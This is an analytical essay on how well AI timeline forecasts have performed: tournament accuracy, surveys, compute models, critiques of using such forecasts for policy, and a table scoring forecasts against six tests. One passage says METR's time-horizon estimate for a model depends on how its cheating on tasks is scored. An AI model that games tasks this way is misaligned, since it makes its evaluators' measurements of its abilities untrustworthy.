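By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

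| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Better language models raised all four results together, so the errors are closer to one large miss than to four independent ones.

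Participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also forecast at least thirty times as much carbon capture from the air as facilities achieved. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

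Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy a good deal, and there is weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

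People who work in AI have forecast more accurately over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which respondents forecast scores on five benchmarks related to AI research. The median forecasts were mostly close to the actual scores. The typical respondent was a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040 and worried about the consequences. Predicting a benchmark score one year ahead is much easier than predicting it three years ahead, so the survey result doesn't make up for the tournament's miss.

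### Surveys and the wording of questions

In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The combined forecast for when all occupations would become fully automatable was a 50% chance by 2116.

Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that automating labour also requires economic deployment. That can't be the whole explanation, because the question was about when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The surveyed researchers seem to have pictured different things by "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues also report that even when the definition stays the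 same, the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, which is more than most input errors in a compute model would shift it.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

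Those conditional dates are easy to misquote. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Even so, this is a large change from 2022, when the tournament's median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions and the participants differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole change.

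The wording of the panel's questions has also caused problems. An early question asked what share of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. These are different quantities, because a panellist who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it moderate. After critics including titotal pointed this out, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. Another objection was that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, which left sceptics with no suitable option.

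### Judgement over decades

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. Readers therefore can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and several colleagues published a longer test in 2023, using estimates that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 of the chances of certain political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage.

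The difference may arise because a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that a specialist can follow, whereas a border can change within weeks of a political collapse. If so, experts should be better at predicting data centre construction than the year in which an AI system first matches people, which nobody has seen happen. The result also reflects only one of the ways history could have gone. Tetlock and his colleagues calculated that the specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had obtained a bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

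### Has judgement beaten the compute models?

The two approaches have rarely forecast the same quantity, but they can be roughly compared on the size of training runs. The superforecasters' price and spending forecasts for 2024 together imply a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fivefold growth over the following year would bring that to a quarter of the compute xAI used for Grok 4. Cotra's 2020 projection for 2025 was only about 20% too low, although she made it two years before the superforecasters made theirs.

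Her success was partly luck, because her 2020 estimate of the price of compute was apparently too high, which offset a budget that was too large. At the price she estimated in 2022, the same $1 billion budget would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times Grok 4's total.

The superforecasters' estimate of algorithmic progress was closer than Cotra's to a later measurement of about a threefold improvement a year. Their halving time of 1.6 years is equivalent to a 1.5-fold improvement a year, compared with Cotra's 1.3-fold. However, they were answering a narrower question than she was.

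Cotra's model does not forecast benchmark scores, so it cannot be compared directly with forecasters' predictions of what AI systems can do. Tournament forecasters underestimated progress in their forecasts for 2024 and 2025. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who combined trends with judgement, overestimated it, with actual progress at about 65% of the pace they predicted. Neither error shows which method would better predict the arrival of human-level AI.

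Forecasts based on judgement have been no better than compute models at predicting AI progress, and clearly worse at predicting the growth of compute itself. This conclusion is based on only two inputs and four related test results. The two approaches are also not fully separate. Some tournament teams cited Cotra to support their higher spending forecasts, and Cotra chose her horizon lengths and weights by judgement.

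More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The experts will score much better if he has, while the superforecasters will score only slightly better if he hasn't, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

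## Whether compute-based forecasts count as science

Compute models have predicted AI progress at least as well as tournament forecasters have, but that doesn't make them good enough to act on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think some forecasts about AI should have no influence on policy. Others accept most of the compute models' weaknesses and still find their forecasts useful.

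### A reference class, a theory or a track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't mind researchers making such estimates or companies using them. But a government that acts on one may impose costs on people, for example by restricting the release of AI models that anybody can download, and it owes those people a justification. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

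- **A reference class**, which is a set of similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city.
- **A tested theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having observed one. They know from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size, and they can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe.
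- **A forecaster's record** of accurate predictions about other things.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has none of these. They say little about arrival dates, except that assumptions about the brain's computation are far shakier than those behind asteroid estimates.

In the asteroid example, astronomers need a curve to extrapolate and a threshold on that curve. Compute forecasters have a curve, because Epoch AI has records of many training runs and Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are a decent reference class for the price of computing, but they lack a threshold, because no tested theory gives the number of FLOP that a human-level system needs. When applied to dates, the objection therefore holds for the training requirement and mostly fails for the growth of compute.

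Yudkowsky fears AI far more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he makes much the same objection. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he writes that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He says only the computing power available has a usable graph. He illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law held exactly, nobody could calculate when the minimum would reach a given level without knowing what it is today.

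Yudkowsky also proposed a backtest of algorithmic progress. If better methods halve the compute requirement only every two or three years, researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 AI system with about fifty times as much compute. He doubted this, because in 2006 making a neural network deeper mostly didn't help. At the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI later measured, the factor is about 14 million instead of fifty, so the example is stronger evidence against Cotra's rate than against the idea of effective compute. But perhaps no amount of compute would have been enough with 2006 methods, in which case effective compute can't compare methods from such different periods.

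Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records can't, in practice, show whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates tiny risks. One forecaster states the true probability of every event, and another also knows the true probabilities but never states a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher.

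Forecasts of arrival dates mostly avoid this difficulty because the probabilities in dispute are larger. If one forecaster correctly gives each of a set of events a 50% chance and another gives each 20%, about thirty independent events would distinguish them with the same confidence under the same rule. AI forecasters have fewer independent events than that. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament were close to a single event because they all rose as language models improved.

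The tournament participants also disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive, though less than they did about extinction. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed about fourfold on the chance of transformative AI by 2070. They differed eightfold on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which the median expert put at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. Cotra could only guess at that chance in her report, where she gave 10% to "none of these".

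One reply is that governments can't avoid making assumptions about dates. A government with no plans for human-level AI before 2040 is assuming it won't arrive by then, which is just as hard to justify. Written probabilities at least let others check later who was right. This is a good answer to the view that having no forecast is neutral, but it doesn't justify believing any particular date. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard seems right for a costly restriction that depends on a date, but it is too strict for something like a public laboratory for testing AI systems, which would be useful whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or 2050.

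### Careful estimates without an established field

Karnofsky faced a related complaint when he presented Cotra's work to general readers in 2021. AI forecasting was not an established field, so readers had no expert consensus to adopt. He argued that careful estimates could still have some value.

Whether he was right depends on how much Cotra's care improved her forecast. It helped with physical compute, where her figure for 2025 was much closer to the actual one than the figure implied by the superforecasters' answers. It helped less with the training requirement, because spreading the probability evenly between her lowest and highest reference points would have given a median date only six years from hers. Still, she had written down every input, so Crox could find out which growth rates were wrong, which he couldn't have done with a bare opinion.

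Yudkowsky worries that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations makes readers trust its conclusion more, even if the whole approach is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that people believe a claim about risk more readily when it comes with a number. They are right about how readers react, but vaguer forecasts would be no more accurate and much harder to correct.

### What RAND's ratings mean

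Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people use to judge when AGI will arrive.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation they give |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Compute is necessary but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Shift towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may break if methods change |
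| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and inputs matter too much |
| Economic forecasts | Low | Nobody agrees on how AI will spread |

According to a note under their table, the ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. A "high" rating for compute trends therefore means that separate measurements agree about the growth of compute, which is no reason to believe a date calculated from that growth.

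The other two high ratings look generous even on those terms. According to the review itself, the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest forecasts, and forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives. Surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, but the people behind them read one another's work and react to the same new AI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

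The researchers found references that did not exist and claims stated too confidently in the drafts that language models wrote for the review, so they checked every citation against its source. The review synthesizes other people's work, so its ratings are informed judgements rather than new evidence.

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to the early days of climate projection and pandemic modelling, when the stakes were high, researchers understood the processes poorly, and the events were too rare to show whether forecasts were calibrated. The climate comparison is too generous to AI forecasting, because climate modellers in the 1970s already had physics that linked greenhouse gases to warming, while AI forecasters have no comparable theory linking compute to ability. Several of the 1970s climate projections also turned out to be fairly accurate.

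The review's most useful recommendation is independent replication, in which outsiders rebuild models such as Cotra's. Sarma and colleagues also recommend building rival models with a different structure, assigning critics to find conditions under which a forecast fails, and publishing a list of the assumptions in each major model.

Individuals have already done some of this checking on their own initiative. titotal found errors in the *AI 2027* model, AI Impacts found a column error in Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that DeepMind had fitted its scaling law badly. Since these scattered checks found several errors, a systematic effort would probably find more.

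Independence also matters for the benchmarks that forecasters use. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This gave outsiders less reason to trust the score, though it doesn't show that the score was wrong.

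### Do forecasters agree on what counts as evidence?

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a field pre-paradigmatic if its researchers did not yet agree on which questions to ask or what would count as an answer. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting may be such a field. If they are right, more data may not settle its disputes, and researchers may first need a new way of thinking about intelligence. The review also uses the term "Kuhnian crisis", which does not fit, because Kuhn meant the breakdown of standards that a field once shared, and forecasters of human-level AI have never had such standards.

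The description fits disputes about AI ability. METR estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating, and forecasters have no accepted rule for choosing which figure to extrapolate. AI abilities are also uneven. As the review points out, a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to human-level AI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% involves.

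The label "speculation" doesn't fit the measurement of compute. Forecasters agree on the unit and on the main ways to estimate a training run, and Epoch AI publishes error bands. People working on this part of the subject also change their minds in response to new data. Alexander, for example, thinks highly of Cotra's report but accepted the later growth data as evidence against her date.

A practical test of whether these forecasts count as science is whether people who disagree about them can name in advance a result that would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues propose watching how models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle new kinds of problems. Rising benchmark scores alone wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them. But there is no agreed way to tell whether a model has understood a new problem or matched it to similar ones in its training data.

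The AI researcher François Chollet and his colleagues designed the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 so that models would find it hard to succeed by memorising. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%. Sarma and colleagues still considered it unclear whether the models had become better at abstract reasoning or only at this kind of test.

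### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

Moore's law started as an observation about chips and became a plan. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps in the 1990s, and manufacturers believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". They call this effect reflexivity and expect it in AI too, because a forecast that human-level AI is near can attract money and researchers, which speeds up the work. The size of the effect is hard to establish because companies may also be spending heavily out of fear that a competitor will get there first.

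A reflexive forecast, one that influences the outcome it predicts, can still be accurate. Forecasts of chip performance were good for decades, perhaps partly because engineers aimed at them. But the success of a reflexive forecast is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the causes, and a trend that depends on people's confidence may end when they lose it.

An optimistic forecast can also speed up the growth of compute by attracting investment, but this doesn't change how much compute human-level AI requires. Suppose the estimated compute gap is a factor of a million, and the forecast persuades investors to raise growth from fivefold to sixfold a year. The gap would then close in 7.7 years instead of 8.6. If the true requirement is a thousand times larger than estimated, reaching human-level AI would take about four years longer at either rate.

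Yudkowsky put a related objection to Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. Kurzweil expected human-equivalent AI and then decades more of Moore's law at its usual pace. Yudkowsky asked why machines that could think thousands of times faster than people wouldn't speed up chip design and break the trend. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as a cause, when it was the result of human work and would change if the workers did. Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model address his objection by calculating the effect of AI on research.

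### Does doubt about a model move the date?

People who expect human-level AI soon may hear that they should forecast a later date because they could be wrong. Yudkowsky gives this argument to a fictional character, Humbali, near the end of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Humbali reasons that someone who expects AI well before 2050 is more confident than Cotra, because they have packed the probability into fewer years. Humbali concludes that a humbler person should spread the probability out, which pushes the median later.

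Yudkowsky replies that spreading probability over more years isn't always modest, because it takes probability away from the near ones. A median 50,000 years away, for example, implies roughly a 99% chance that human-level AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which is an extremely confident claim.

The arrival formula gives the same answer if the uncertainty is about the training requirement. The table assumes a gap of a million, fivefold growth, and a bell-shaped distribution for the requirement on a logarithmic scale. It shows the effect of doubling that distribution's standard deviation.

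| Standard deviation of the requirement | Arrival within 3 years | Median arrival | Arrival after more than 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 orders of magnitude | 0.5% | 8.6 years | 0.1% |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 10% | 8.6 years | 7% |

The median stays the same, but very early and very late arrivals both become much more likely. The increase from 0.5% to 10% in the chance of a very early arrival matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for the next three years.

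Some kinds of uncertainty push the forecast toward later dates. If the standard deviation of the estimate of required compute is six orders of magnitude, a sixth of the distribution lies below the compute already in use. The forecaster has to discard that part because no human-level system exists, which moves the median to 10.3 years. Uncertainty about the growth rate also stretches the late side of the forecast more than the early side. Arrival takes 17.2 years if the logarithmic growth rate is half what the forecaster assumed, and 5.7 years if it is 50% higher. The possibility that growth stops altogether also moves the median later.

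Doubt about methods may instead be a reason to expect human-level AI sooner. Yudkowsky argues that people keep learning how to build AI, so an estimate based on today's methods will probably turn out too high. He has an imaginary opponent point out that the same reasoning would have led Moravec in 1988 to expect human-level AI even before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, and says he also moves his own expected dates a little later because things tend to take longer than he first guesses.

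Alexander calls the opposite mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". In Astral Codex Ten, he describes critics who noticed that Cotra's model might be wrong and concluded that they could keep expecting nothing unusual. Her main error turned out to be in her estimate of algorithmic progress, and it made her forecast date too late. He therefore treats such models as weak evidence that slightly reduces near-total uncertainty.

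Alexander is right about the logic, but one forecast can't establish which way forecasts usually err. The tournament's superforecasters also expected slower progress than occurred, while most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 failed and progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted for its first year. Concluding from a model's flaws that danger is close would be just as much of a mistake. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. General doubt about a model should widen the forecast's range, but moving the median requires a specific reason.

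### The six tests applied

Each verdict in this table is a judgement, given with its main reason. The AI rows cover the published forecasts, and the last four rows cover the fields used for comparison.

| Forecast or field | Target others can score | Conditions stated | Link checked on new data | Uncertainty carried through | Repeated outcomes | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
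| Moravec | Partly: hardware prices are clear, human intelligence less so | Partly: he assumed steady price falls but said less about software | No: household robots lagged behind the hardware | No: he gave single dates | Partly: the hardware arrived on time, the robots did not | Partly: others made their own estimates of the brain |
| Kurzweil | Yes: his bet on the Turing test has written rules | Partly: he assumed that computing growth would speed up | No: he equated capacity with intelligence | No: he gave single years | Yes: volunteers scored 277 statements | Partly: outsiders scored the predictions, not the method |
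| Cotra | Partly: economic growth is measurable, but her dates concern affordability | Yes: she assumed business as usual | No: the model predicts nothing below the transformative level | Partly: prices and algorithms had single growth rates | Partly: compute for 2025 was close, algorithmic progress was not | Partly: others reran it with new inputs |
| Davidson | Partly: "readily" automating a task needs judgement | Yes: the model sets out its assumptions on investment and automation | No: nobody has measured automation against compute | Yes: he ran it 10,000 times with varied inputs | Partly: growth to 2025 was faster than he assumed | Partly: Crox reran it, and a critic checked the code |
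| Direct Approach | Partly: judges could test imitation, but not research ability | Yes: Epoch AI assumed that trends continue | Partly: developers can predict loss, but not ability from loss | Partly: it gives a distribution, but from guessed inputs | Partly: only the predictions of loss repeat | Partly: Convergence Analysis varied the inputs |
| Extrapolations of METR's trend | Partly: no task exceeds 30 hours | Partly: the cause of the trend is often left unstated | Partly: later horizons grew faster than the long trend | No: the published interval omits most of the uncertainty | Partly: each new model adds a result, but a noisy one | Partly: outsiders refitted curves to METR's data |
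| *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model | Partly: the coder is well defined, but hard to check from outside | Partly: the key growth assumption was not prominent at first | No: the data can't yet show the shape of the curve | Partly: simulations vary the inputs, but the curve's shape is a guess | Partly: the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 | Partly: titotal checked the code and found errors |
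| Epidemics | Yes: health agencies count cases and deaths | Partly: scenarios state them, but many forecasts did not | Yes: new counts arrive every week | Partly: many intervals were too narrow | Yes: researchers have scored half a million forecasts of deaths | Yes: rival teams forecast the same outcomes |
| Technology costs | Yes: products have prices | Yes: the laws assume a steady trend or a level of production | Yes: later solar prices stayed within the forecast interval | Yes: a formula gives the error at each horizon | Yes: one study alone made 6,391 test forecasts | Partly: the method's developers ran most of the tests |
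| Climate | Yes: scientists measure surface temperature | Yes: modellers publish their emissions assumptions | Yes: 14 of 17 projections passed after adjustment for forcing | Partly: Hansen gave three scenarios without probabilities | Yes: new temperatures arrive every year | Yes: separate groups built the models |
| Forecasting tournament | Yes: questions had fixed wording and dates | Partly: teams recorded reasons but gave bare probabilities | No: short-term accuracy did not track views about 2100 | Partly: forecasters gave probabilities, but set them too low for AI | Partly: 38 of 172 questions had resolved by 2025 | No: others can repeat a question but can't rebuild a judgement |
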